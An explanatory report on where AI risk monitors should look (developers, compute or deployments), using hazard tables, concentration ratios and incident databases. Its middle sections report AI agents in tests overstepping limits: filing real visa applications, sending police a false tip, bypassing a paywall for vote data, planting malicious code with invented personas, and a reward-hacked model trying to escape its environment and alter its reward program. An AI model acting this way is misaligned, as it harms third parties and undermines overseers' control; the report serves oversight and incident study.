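# Choosing targets for AI risk monitoring: developers, compute or deployments

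## Three places to watch for AI risk

AI risk monitoring means gathering information about harm that AI systems cause or could cause. Companies monitor their own products to catch faults and abuse. Governments monitor AI to learn about dangers that companies overlook or don't disclose, and auditors, researchers and newspapers do some monitoring too. None of them has enough people to look everywhere, so each has to choose a monitoring target, the place where it focuses its effort.

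A monitor can watch developers, compute or deployments. Developers are the organisations that train AI models, and frontier developers train the most capable ones. Compute means both the chips and data centers that do the calculating and the amount of calculation they do. Deployments are AI systems in use by people or organisations, and a deployer is whoever puts a system to use. The same danger produces different evidence in each place, and in some places it produces no visible evidence.

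### From chip to harm

Suppose a company wants to train a new language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first and most computationally intensive stage of training as weeks or months of work on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whether the company owns or rents these chips, the first traces of the new model appear in compute records, which include chip orders, customer names, power use and the workloads on the machines. A monitor can learn from these records that somebody is running a very large computation, and often who is paying for it, but can learn very little about what the finished model will do.

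The developer then refines the model for particular tasks and tests it. Its own engineers start using it, perhaps months before the public does. This is internal use, meaning a developer's own use of a model, including in tests, before or without public release. The company holds the records from this stage, which are test results and logs of what the model did. Bengio and colleagues identify internal use as an area where outsiders know especially little.

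The developer then releases the model by letting other firms connect their software to it, and a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on it to answer customers' questions. The assistant wrongly tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together. She takes both and ends up in hospital. The evidence now comes from the deployment and includes the chain's chat logs, the customer's complaint, the hospital's notes and perhaps an incident report to a regulator or a public database.

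*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts post-deployment data into three kinds: how firms integrate and use a model, how it is used within a particular application, and what impacts and incidents follow. In the pharmacy case, the developer has the first kind, the chain has the second, and the hospital has most of the third. The developer may have a copy of the fatal-looking answer but no way to know that someone swallowed the pills. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that no single actor can see every sign of harm.

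In real cases, the stages overlap. Different companies may handle different stages, or one large company can own the data center, train the model and sell the product. The three targets are therefore best understood as places where different records accumulate, whoever owns them.

### Training a model, running it, and giving it away

A model is first trained and then run to produce answers, which engineers call "inference". The difference matters to a monitor because training is one huge job at a few sites, while running a popular model involves an enormous number of small jobs. The pharmacy's bad advice came from one of these small jobs.

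Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures speed. Some laws set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a rule covers a model or its developer.

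The amount of compute used in a model's main training run is a weaker guide to what the model can do than it used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that since the start of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refinement after that run and from letting models calculate for longer before they answer.

Monitoring also depends on who holds the finished model. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers. When a developer keeps the weights private, requests pass through machines that it or its partners control, and those machines can log them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. If the pharmacy chain had downloaded such a model, the developer would have had no log of the conversation and no way to switch the assistant off.

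*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. It also noted that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Monitoring the developer after a model's release would miss most harm of that kind.

### Hazards, near misses, incidents and exposure

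A loose carpet on a staircase is a hazard, something that could lead to harm, whether or not it has yet. If someone trips on it but grabs the rail in time, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If someone else falls and breaks a wrist, that is an incident. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, which here means how often people use the stairs. Two falls in a month would be much more alarming in a family house than in a railway station, where far more people use the stairs.

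The same words fit the pharmacy. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and the customer's stay in hospital is one. The hazard had been there since the model came out of training prone to a mistake about those two medicines. Every earlier customer who got the same answer and then checked with a pharmacist was a near miss. The exposure is the number of people who asked. (For AI systems generally it might be conversations held or miles driven. Writers on the labour market use "AI exposure" for something else, namely how far AI could affect an occupation.)

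Official definitions do not all draw these lines in the same place. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the version of the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy. It counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
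- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an AI hazard, so this scheme counts near misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts them as incidents. Anyone who compares the two totals without accounting for this difference will get a wrong answer.

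Near misses are worth collecting because they reveal hazards before anyone is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries collect them routinely, but AI has no widely used system for doing so. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats how far a risk has materialised and who sends and receives reports as separate design choices. A reporting scheme could, for example, accept reports of near misses from companies and reports of actual injuries from anyone.

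### Whom a rule covers, whom a monitor watches, and who must act

Debates about AI oversight often treat these three questions as one, although the answers can be three different parties. In the pharmacy case, a law might cover the developer because of the size of its training run, but the first sign of trouble would still appear at the pharmacy chain. The chain could turn the assistant off immediately, but the developer would have to correct the underlying model.

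In 2023 Toner and Fist drew lessons from a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI. They suggested that data-center operators could run know-your-customer checks on buyers of very large amounts of compute, partly to find models that should fall under reporting rules for developers. Such a check requires a seller to establish who its customer is and, under some rules, whom that customer serves. The monitor would look at data centers even though the duty to report would fall on developers.

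The European Union has a version of this that runs in the other direction, with warnings about developers coming from deployments. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, has opened a channel where firms that build products on someone else's model can report concerns about it. The Office oversees the providers of general-purpose models, systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms. National authorities oversee most of the rest, which would probably include the pharmacy.

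Monitoring can also happen without anyone having a duty to act on what it finds. The US government has a small testing center, until recently named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that examines frontier models under voluntary agreements. Nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes, and hiring more inspectors would not change that.

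### Who does the watching, and with what

Most monitoring happens inside companies, because that is where most of the records are. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement at AI providers. Automatic filters screen requests and answers as they pass, and slower, more thorough programs re-examine whatever the filters flagged. Providers also periodically review the logs for patterns the filters missed. People have to sort the resulting alerts, so even a company with complete access to its own logs runs short of staff time.

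Outside evaluators come next. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is not legally binding, as Eastland noted in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* when the companies signed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, since Transformer found that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK government's AI Security Institute, but the concern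 about auditors paid by the companies they assess remains.

Government teams are small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the US center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and adds that the center has no permanent head. Transformer includes a government loan and puts the US figure at about $15 million for the year, with the British institute getting almost six times the funding and having more than three times the staff. By either estimate, the US has much the smaller team, even though its companies build the strongest models. Jay Obernolte, the congressman who sponsored a bill to write the center into law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the hearing FedScoop covered, the White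 House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that people able to test these models can easily earn more in the private sector. The center would therefore still be short of qualified staff even with a bigger budget.

The EU AI Office has more staff and more work for them to do. Politis reports that its two units dealing with compliance and with the risks of the most advanced models employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts during 2027, which would bring the total to about 110. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose AI alone.

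Access is also scarce. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel developers to hand over information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. Pisonero Hernández reported this change ahead of time in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. The American center still depends on companies' consent.

The rest are researchers, journalists and the volunteers who keep incident databases. They have the least access and work mostly from information that is already public.

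### Targeted and general monitoring

Targeted monitoring concentrates effort where risk seems highest, as when a tax office audits returns that look suspicious. General monitoring covers all places, either through random checks, like a tax office's random audits, or through reports open to anyone.

One reason to target frontier developers is that Toner and Fist expected new capabilities to appear first in models that take enormous amounts of compute to develop. Few companies can pay for that, so a small team of experts can get to know all of them well. But Toner and Fist also warned that many harms, including algorithmic discrimination and disinformation, do not arise mainly from the most advanced systems. The pharmacy's assistant could easily run on a cheap model that is two years old. If inspectors visit only frontier developers, they will find problems only there, and next year's plan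 will look well founded even if there are problems elsewhere.

General monitoring can break that circle, but random checks are a poor way to find rare events. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a reviewer who reads a thousand at random has about one chance in a thousand of seeing a bad one. Reports from the people involved work better for rare harms. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. That is a large share for automatic monitoring to have missed in systems that operators were watching closely. However, these were failures in running services and did not necessarily injure anyone, so the share may be quite different for harm to users.

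The OECD's framework would let anyone file a report. When Perset and colleagues described the framework, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor still drew on news from reputable outlets, with public submissions planned. News coverage and public reports both depend on somebody noticing the harm and connecting it with an AI system. The customer in hospital may blame the pills or her own memory. She may not know that the pharmacy's assistant was an AI system, although EU rules have required disclosure since August 2026.

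## Tracing each hazard to where it starts and where it first shows

The first step in choosing a monitoring target is to take hazards one at a time and ask four questions about each:

1. Where does the cause lie?
2. Where does the first sign appear?
3. Who holds the record of that sign?
4. How long after the sign does harm follow?

Asking what causes a hazard is standard practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a risk identification stage, in which an organisation looks for the sources of a risk, the events that might follow and their consequences. A company can do this for its own product and then check its own records. An outside monitor also has to know who has the evidence and whether there will still be time to act on it.

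Suppose a warehouse freezer fails overnight, and the chicken inside thaws and then refreezes when the power returns. Four days later, people who ate at a restaurant across town fall ill. The cause is in the warehouse, and the first sign is a rise in the freezer's temperature log, which the warehouse manager holds. An inspector who visits only restaurants will find a clean kitchen and a careful cook, and will miss both the cause and the first sign.

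"First sign" here means the earliest record somebody could have used to spot the trouble, even if nobody looked at it, as with a temperature log the manager never opens.

### Six hazards

The table applies the questions to six AI hazards. The times in the last column are rough estimates.

| Hazard | Where the cause lies | Where the first sign appears | Who holds the record | Time from sign to harm |
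|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model files | Weak security at the developer or its data-center host | Access logs and outgoing traffic | Developer, and the host if the developer rents machines | Days to months |
| A model exceeding its limits during testing | Training and the design of the test | Log of the test | Whoever runs the test | Seconds, if the model can reach the internet |
| Undeclared large training run | A decision inside the developer | Chip orders, power use and workloads | Data-center operator, chip seller, power company | Months |
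| Misuse through a hosted service | The user's intent, and safeguards that fail to stop it | Requests to the model | Developer, or a cloud company that runs the model for it | Hours to weeks |
| Misuse of a downloaded model | The user's intent, and abilities in the released files | Usually the harm itself | Victim, police, or a platform where the output appears | Usually none |
| Harm to users of a chatbot | Training and the deployer's design | Conversations | Deployer, and often the developer | Minutes to months |

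Stealing a model means copying its weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Someone watching the traffic could notice a transfer that large, but a thief could spread it over weeks. Harm comes later because the thief still has to find enough chips to run the model and then use it. Developers are not always the first to disclose their own security lapses. In *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, the reporter Nolan (2026) revealed that the company had left documents about a model in an unsecured data store. Such documents are far less dangerous than the model's weights.

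A model may exceed its limits in a test because of its training, a badly built test, or both. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. ITmedia's Japanese news report *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* covers the company's initial analysis. A misconfigured test environment at an outside firm gave the models internet access, although their instructions said they had none. In at least one case, a real website had the same name as the invented target. Anthropic also suspected that the models themselves tended to explain away evidence against their first assumption and were willing to risk real damage to finish a task.

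The log of such a test belongs to whoever runs it, which may be an outsider. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs in its own cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. One agent (a model that acts by itself using software tools) tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. When an agent has a live connection, damage may follow the first sign within seconds.

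An undeclared training run starts with a decision by a few people in a company, which outsiders are unlikely to see. The run itself is much harder to hide from the data-center operator, and the chip seller and the power company each see part of it. Training, refinement and testing all take time, so harm is probably months away, although internal use could cause it sooner. The weak point in this row of the table is that the developer may own the data center, in which case the best record belongs to the company that chose not to declare the run.

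Misuse through a hosted service starts with someone outside the company who wants to do harm, and with safeguards that fail to stop them. It first shows in the requests they send. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to run a coordinated hacking campaign. The requests had passed through the service from the start, but the company recognised them only once the campaign was under way. How much time a monitor has depends on the crime. A scam message can do damage within hours, while a break-in at a well-defended company may take weeks of preparation.

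Misuse of a downloaded model leaves much less evidence, because the developer can't see how the model is used after the download. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice on his own laptop leaves no log that anyone else can read. The first record may be the grandmother's call to her bank, after the money has gone. A tester could have found the voice-cloning ability before the model's release, but could not have known who would use it or on whom.

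When a chatbot harms its users, the first sign is usually in the conversations. The bad advice from the pharmacy assistant could do harm within hours, while a lonely user might slide into an unhealthy attachment over several months. In both cases, the cause may lie in the model's training, the deployer's instructions to it, or how the product encourages people to keep talking. The deployer probably has the log, but an employee could read the whole conversation without recognising the problem. The essay *toward a public science of model behavior* points out how hard it is to write down what appropriate behaviour would be in a mental-health conversation with a vulnerable user. Deciding reliably whether a particular reply breaks that standard is harder still.

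For stolen files and failed tests, the cause and the first sign are usually in the same organisation, while for the other four hazards they are further apart. Even a hazard that starts and first appears in one place can go unnoticed there for months, as the visa case below shows.

### The visa applications

In 2026 Anthropic tested an unreleased research model on tasks that included filling in a practice copy of a government form. Sometimes the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. This happened several times in the same evaluation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. The fullest press account of the company's report is Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

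Anthropic did not name the agency, but *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies the form as a visa application on a live US State Department website. The model filed 20 applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May 2026 and the other 19 to August. (PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the August batch in 2025, apparently by mistake.) The department did not process any of them because all 20 were incomplete, a spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

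Nobody was harmed, which makes this a series of near misses, but US federal guidance published the following week would probably classify it as a "control incident". As Hoefer explains, the guidance uses that term when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases where an attacker is mainly responsible for steering the model, so the cause has to be the AI system itself.

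According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Training can teach that habit. In one common method, reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in an artificial environment and a program rewards its successes. If the environment has a loophole, the model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. ITmedia reports that when Anthropic reviewed the environments it was using in April 2026, it found loopholes, broken tasks or faulty settings in more than 10% of them.

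To test how much this mattered, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where reward hacking had occurred or looked possible. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and change the program that rewarded it. Neither the same model before this training nor the company's released models behaved as dangerously. The experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, and Anthropic does not consider reward hacking the only cause of such behaviour. Still, the results make training a plausible source of the visa applications, alongside a practice form that sometimes broke and a test that left the real website accessible, all three of which the developer controlled.

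The log of the test would have recorded the instruction, the missing practice form, the move to the real site and the submission. So, in principle, somebody at Anthropic could have read about the first application on the day the model filed it in May.

Anthropic's review of its test logs began only in July. According to the passage of its report that PJ Media quotes, the review started with cybersecurity tests, in which the models were meant to have no internet access, and later widened to other tests, including ones that gave Claude access on purpose. Starting with cybersecurity tests was reasonable, because the summer's most serious known incidents had come from them. But the 19 August applications arrived after the review had begun, and the White House says Anthropic did not discover the incidents it reported until late September, about four months after the May application. Anthropic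 told the State Department on October 8, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), and published its report the next day.

Software could probably have caught the applications much sooner. Anthropic has since built tools that detect and block unsafe web actions, and The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the tools stopped every disclosed case when the company tried them. This is good evidence that software could recognize the warning sign when an application was submitted, but weaker evidence that the tools will catch the next problem, since Anthropic already knew what these cases looked like.

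All of this depends on an accurate log, and a model that concealed evidence of its actions would make the developer's log much less useful. In its assessment of the earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that Claude never tried to do this.

**What the compute host could see.** The host could have seen chips running and, if it kept traffic logs, connections to a State Department website in May and August. Encryption would normally have hidden the form itself. The host could have had a record of the connections within seconds but no reason to examine it, because a test that involves browsing the web makes many connections and a visit to a government site is not suspicious on its own.

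**What the State Department could see.** The department received the applications as the model filed them. To its staff, they would have looked like the incomplete forms that any public website receives. Staff might have noticed nineteen in one month if the forms shared wording or a network address, but they would naturally have suspected an ordinary spam program. Nothing known about the forms pointed to an AI company's test.

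Another case from the same report shows how little a website owner can tell about where a problem started. On July 18 a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The department's filter marked it as spam and kept it from investigators, but this gave the police no reason to think that an AI company's test had gone wrong. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and PJ Media reports that the company told the department on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable.

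### Choosing where to look

All three parties in the visa case could have had an early record, but only Anthropic's would have shown what was happening. This suggests monitoring where the sign appears early, where somebody can interpret it, and where the monitor can get the record through a law, a contract or the holder's willingness to share it. A sign is early if there is still time to prevent harm or, after a near miss, a repetition.

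For the visa applications, the rule points to the developer, though it is uncertain whether the last condition holds. Anthropic disclosed the incident voluntarily. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety, then announced that companies must disclose such incidents, but Aydogan notes that its statement included no penalties. Mint cites an AI expert who suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that nobody has detected or disclosed. This suspicion is hard to test without access to the companies' logs.

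Under the rule, the place to monitor for an undeclared training run is the data center, unless the developer owns it. For misuse through a hosted service, it is the service's logs. No place meets all three conditions for a downloaded model, so a monitor has to test the model before release and then rely on reports from victims. For chatbots, a monitor has to choose between conversation logs, which are available early but hard to interpret, and doctors or relatives, who may understand what happened but often find out late.

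When a hazard starts upstream, the easiest mistake is to monitor the place where the harm occurs. The State Department could build a better filter for incomplete visa forms, but that would protect only one website. Claude models also ran commands on a university's server and took map data from a local government's system without paying, and the university and the local government would each need a separate fix. Anthropic could address all three problems at once by cutting off internet access in its internal tests, which it did, and by repairing the training that rewards such behaviour.

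Monitoring a hazard where it starts can also be a mistake if it isn't visible there. The pharmacy assistant's error came from training, but an inspector at the developer would have had to guess which two medicines to ask about. Customers asked about them every day, so the chain's chat logs were the better place to look.

A record can also exist without anyone checking it. Anthropic had its test logs all along, but no search of them turned up these cases until late September. A monitor therefore learns more by asking which logs a company has searched, for what, and how soon after the event than by asking only whether it keeps logs.

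Finally, a monitor can rely too heavily on one holder of information. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that Claude had got around a paywall to collect vote totals from a Georgia state system for a statistics project, without anyone telling it to. Anthropic said the model had not reached the voter registration system or any individual voter's records. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data* reports that the company had told the Georgia secretary of state's office and the White House three weeks earlier. A source told Axios that federal officials urged the state office to make the incident public, but the office did not. A monitor who depended on that office would not have heard about the incident, although Anthropic and the White House already knew.

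## Estimating how widely hazards are spread

After finding where a hazard starts and first appears, a monitor needs to estimate roughly how many such places there are, because a hazard at five companies calls for different monitoring from one on fifty thousand laptops.

### The share held by the largest few

Suppose a town has eight bakeries and the food inspector has time to visit three. If the three largest sell 50%, 20% and 10% of the town's bread, her visits cover 80% of it. Economists call this figure a concentration ratio. If s₁ is the largest actor's share, s₂ the next largest and so on, the share covered by watching the largest k actors is:

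C(k) = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

A hazard is concentrated if C(k) gets close to 100% with no more actors than the monitor can watch. It is spread if C(k) rises slowly no matter how many actors the monitor adds.

The sum is easy, but the inspector has to decide what to measure shares of, and that depends on the hazard. Bread sold is a good measure if she is worried about bad flour. If she is worried about oven fires, she should count ovens, and the eight bakeries may turn out to be about equal. An AI monitor would count the organisations that hold a frontier model's weights if the hazard is stolen model files, and conversations if it is bad advice from chatbots.

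**Developers.** One available measure is computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their models. Epoch AI, a research group, counts in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in operation at that time at roughly 16 million units. Dividing the first set of figures by the second gives C(k) for each k up to five:

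| Developers watched | Compute covered (million H100-equivalents) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 11% |
| and Google DeepMind | 3.3 | 21% |
| and Anthropic | 4.5 | 28% |
| and Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5.5 | 34% |
| and SpaceXAI | 6.1 | 38% |

These estimates are rough. Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The world total depends on how long new chips wait before someone switches them on. If the wait is six months instead of three, the total drops to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to 51%. The rest of the world's AI compute probably goes to smaller language-model companies, to open-weight models that other firms run, and to work such as biology, robotics and choosing which ads people see. A monitor that watched all five developers would probably miss more than half of all AI compute, although much of what it missed would be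 used for advertising.

**Ownership of compute** is much more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so they own very little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's and leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China. Someone looking for undeclared training runs would particularly want to find those chips, so 71% probably overstates the concentration for that purpose.

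**Revenue.** China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A monitor that chose targets by revenue might therefore ignore China, although Chinese companies make the models that people download most.

### Hosted services and downloaded models

In March 2026 the polling company Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. ChatGPT came first with 31%, followed by Google Gemini with 21%, Microsoft Copilot with 11% and Meta AI with 8%. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports the same order for the share of adults who ever use each service, with ChatGPT at 44%.

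Adding these percentages up would overstate C(k), because many people use more than one service. ChatGPT and Gemini together reached between 31% of adults, if every Gemini user also used ChatGPT, and 52%, if none did. A survey like this also counts someone who asked for one recipe the same as someone who works with a chatbot all day. Only 3% of the adults had used Anthropic's Claude that week, yet Anthropic used about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI. Some of that compute went to training, but the gap suggests that the number of users is a poor measure of exposure.

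Use of open-weight models is harder to measure, but it seems to be growing fast. Vercel runs a gateway, a service that passes requests from other companies' software to many different models. Open-weight models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in April 2026, 29% in June and 36% in July, when they accounted for about 9% of spending. Their share of tokens reached 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, which warns that one gateway is not the whole market. Mozilla puts open models at about a third of real-world AI use and 4% of revenue.

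These gateway figures cover open-weight models that run on companies' servers, where someone can log their use. For models that people run on their own machines, download counts are the closest available proxy for use.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In February 2026, people and programs downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 153.6 million times and the next eight makers' models 71.2 million times in total. Among these nine makers, C(1) is 68%, which looks very concentrated.

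However, download counts don't measure how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand point out that an automated test may download the same small model repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve all its customers from that copy. Monitoring Alibaba also wouldn't reveal what people do with Qwen. About three-quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and the smaller ones can run on an ordinary home computer. People also modify the models they download, and 69% of the new modified models in February 2026 were based on Qwen. Hugging Face (2026) reports that developers with no company behind them accounted for 39% of all downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022.

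The makers of downloaded models are therefore few, and the people who run and alter them are many.

### Why counts of reports mislead

Shares of use would be enough if every use were equally risky. Since some systems are far more dangerous than others, monitors also count incident reports. But the number of reports depends on three things at once:

reports = exposure × harm rate × chance of being reported

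Suppose place A is a famous chatbot with a complaint button and many journalists watching it, and place B is a cheap tool that landlords use to screen tenants. Most of the people the tool wrongly rejects never learn that software was involved.

| | Place A | Place B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 90 | 10 |
| Uses | 900 million | 10 million |
| Chance of being reported | 30% | 2% |
| True incidents | 90 ÷ 0.30 = 300 | 10 ÷ 0.02 = 500 |
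| Incidents per million uses | 0.33 | 50 |

A has nine times as many reports as B, but B has more incidents, and its incident rate per use is 150 times A's. The example also shows a weakness in concentration ratios. Because A accounts for 99% of the uses, a monitor who chose targets by usage would watch only A and feel confident in that choice, despite covering just 37.5% of the incidents.

The chance that an incident is reported is usually the hardest of the three to know, because it depends on how many incidents nobody reported. That number can be estimated, but only with more than one source. Suppose the chance at B is 4%. Then B has 250 incidents, fewer than A, although its rate per use is still 75 times higher. A small change in the guess has changed which of the two has more incidents, but not which has the higher rate.

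Small counts add uncertainty. A place that averages ten reports a year could easily get six one year and fourteen the next without any change in safety. If only 2% of incidents are reported, the estimated number of incidents would rise from 300 to 700.

### The two public databases

Most public counts of AI incidents come from the AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each works.

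Contributors send the AI Incident Database mostly news articles, which human editors sort into incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Its contents therefore depend heavily on what these contributors happen to read.

The OECD monitor collects groups of related articles from a news platform and uses language models to pick out those that describe an incident or a hazard. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so an article about a lawsuit months after the event can enter as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem,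 they were left with three individual cases.

The databases also miss many incidents. Before an incident can appear, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If 70% of the remaining incidents passed each of these six steps, only about 12% would pass them all. Sudden and dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers is the most likely to be included. Harm from the landlord's tool would usually be missed because nobody would recognise that AI played a part.

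### Checking the news against California's records

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this distorts the picture for self-driving cars, which are unusual in having both news coverage and mandatory records. The paper uses 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, which occurred between July 2014 and February 2025 and were covered in 565 reports. The average delay between event and report was 170 days. The paper compares these incidents with California's records. Companies that test self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year, or face penalties.

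The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases adapted from epidemic control, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". They did this separately for the news record and for California's. The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

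kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

Slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. When the researchers shifted one record relative to the other by up to six months, the correlation rose from 0.12 to at most 0.20 and was never statistically significant.

This happened with the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Exposure collapsed, and Cruise's collisions in California's records fell almost to zero. But incidents in the news-based record rose slightly during the suspension, because a surge in press coverage had made incidents more likely to be reported.

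The comparison is somewhat unfair to the news record. The state's data cover only California, while the database includes incidents from elsewhere and some involving Teslas supervised by a human driver. The paper also counts 85 months of overlap, although January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. Even so, a state agency that used the news record to decide where to send inspectors would have been relying on something close to noise.

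Calculating an incident rate requires mileage data, which are available for California. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles there between December 2020 and November 2024, and the database recorded 39 incidents over the same period, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate appeared to fall over those four years, but the decline was too small to rule out chance.

News reports were more useful when Abraham and colleagues read them instead of counting them. They looked for signs that a company had started or stopped operating, and picked out Waymo's first listed incident in February 2016, Cruise's first in June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. Two of these dates matched important shifts in California's data. This was their own reading and not a blind test, but it suggests that news reports can be used to find out when a system has arrived somewhere new.

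### Estimating harm without mandatory reports

Most AI systems have nothing like California's collision reports. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to work with weaker evidence, which starts by defining the monitoring question in four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count and a timeframe. In their main case, the subject is conversations between American users and chatbots. The opportunity is that the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

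The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately, using the best tier of evidence available:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings.
2. A combination of partial sources.
3. A range given by experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

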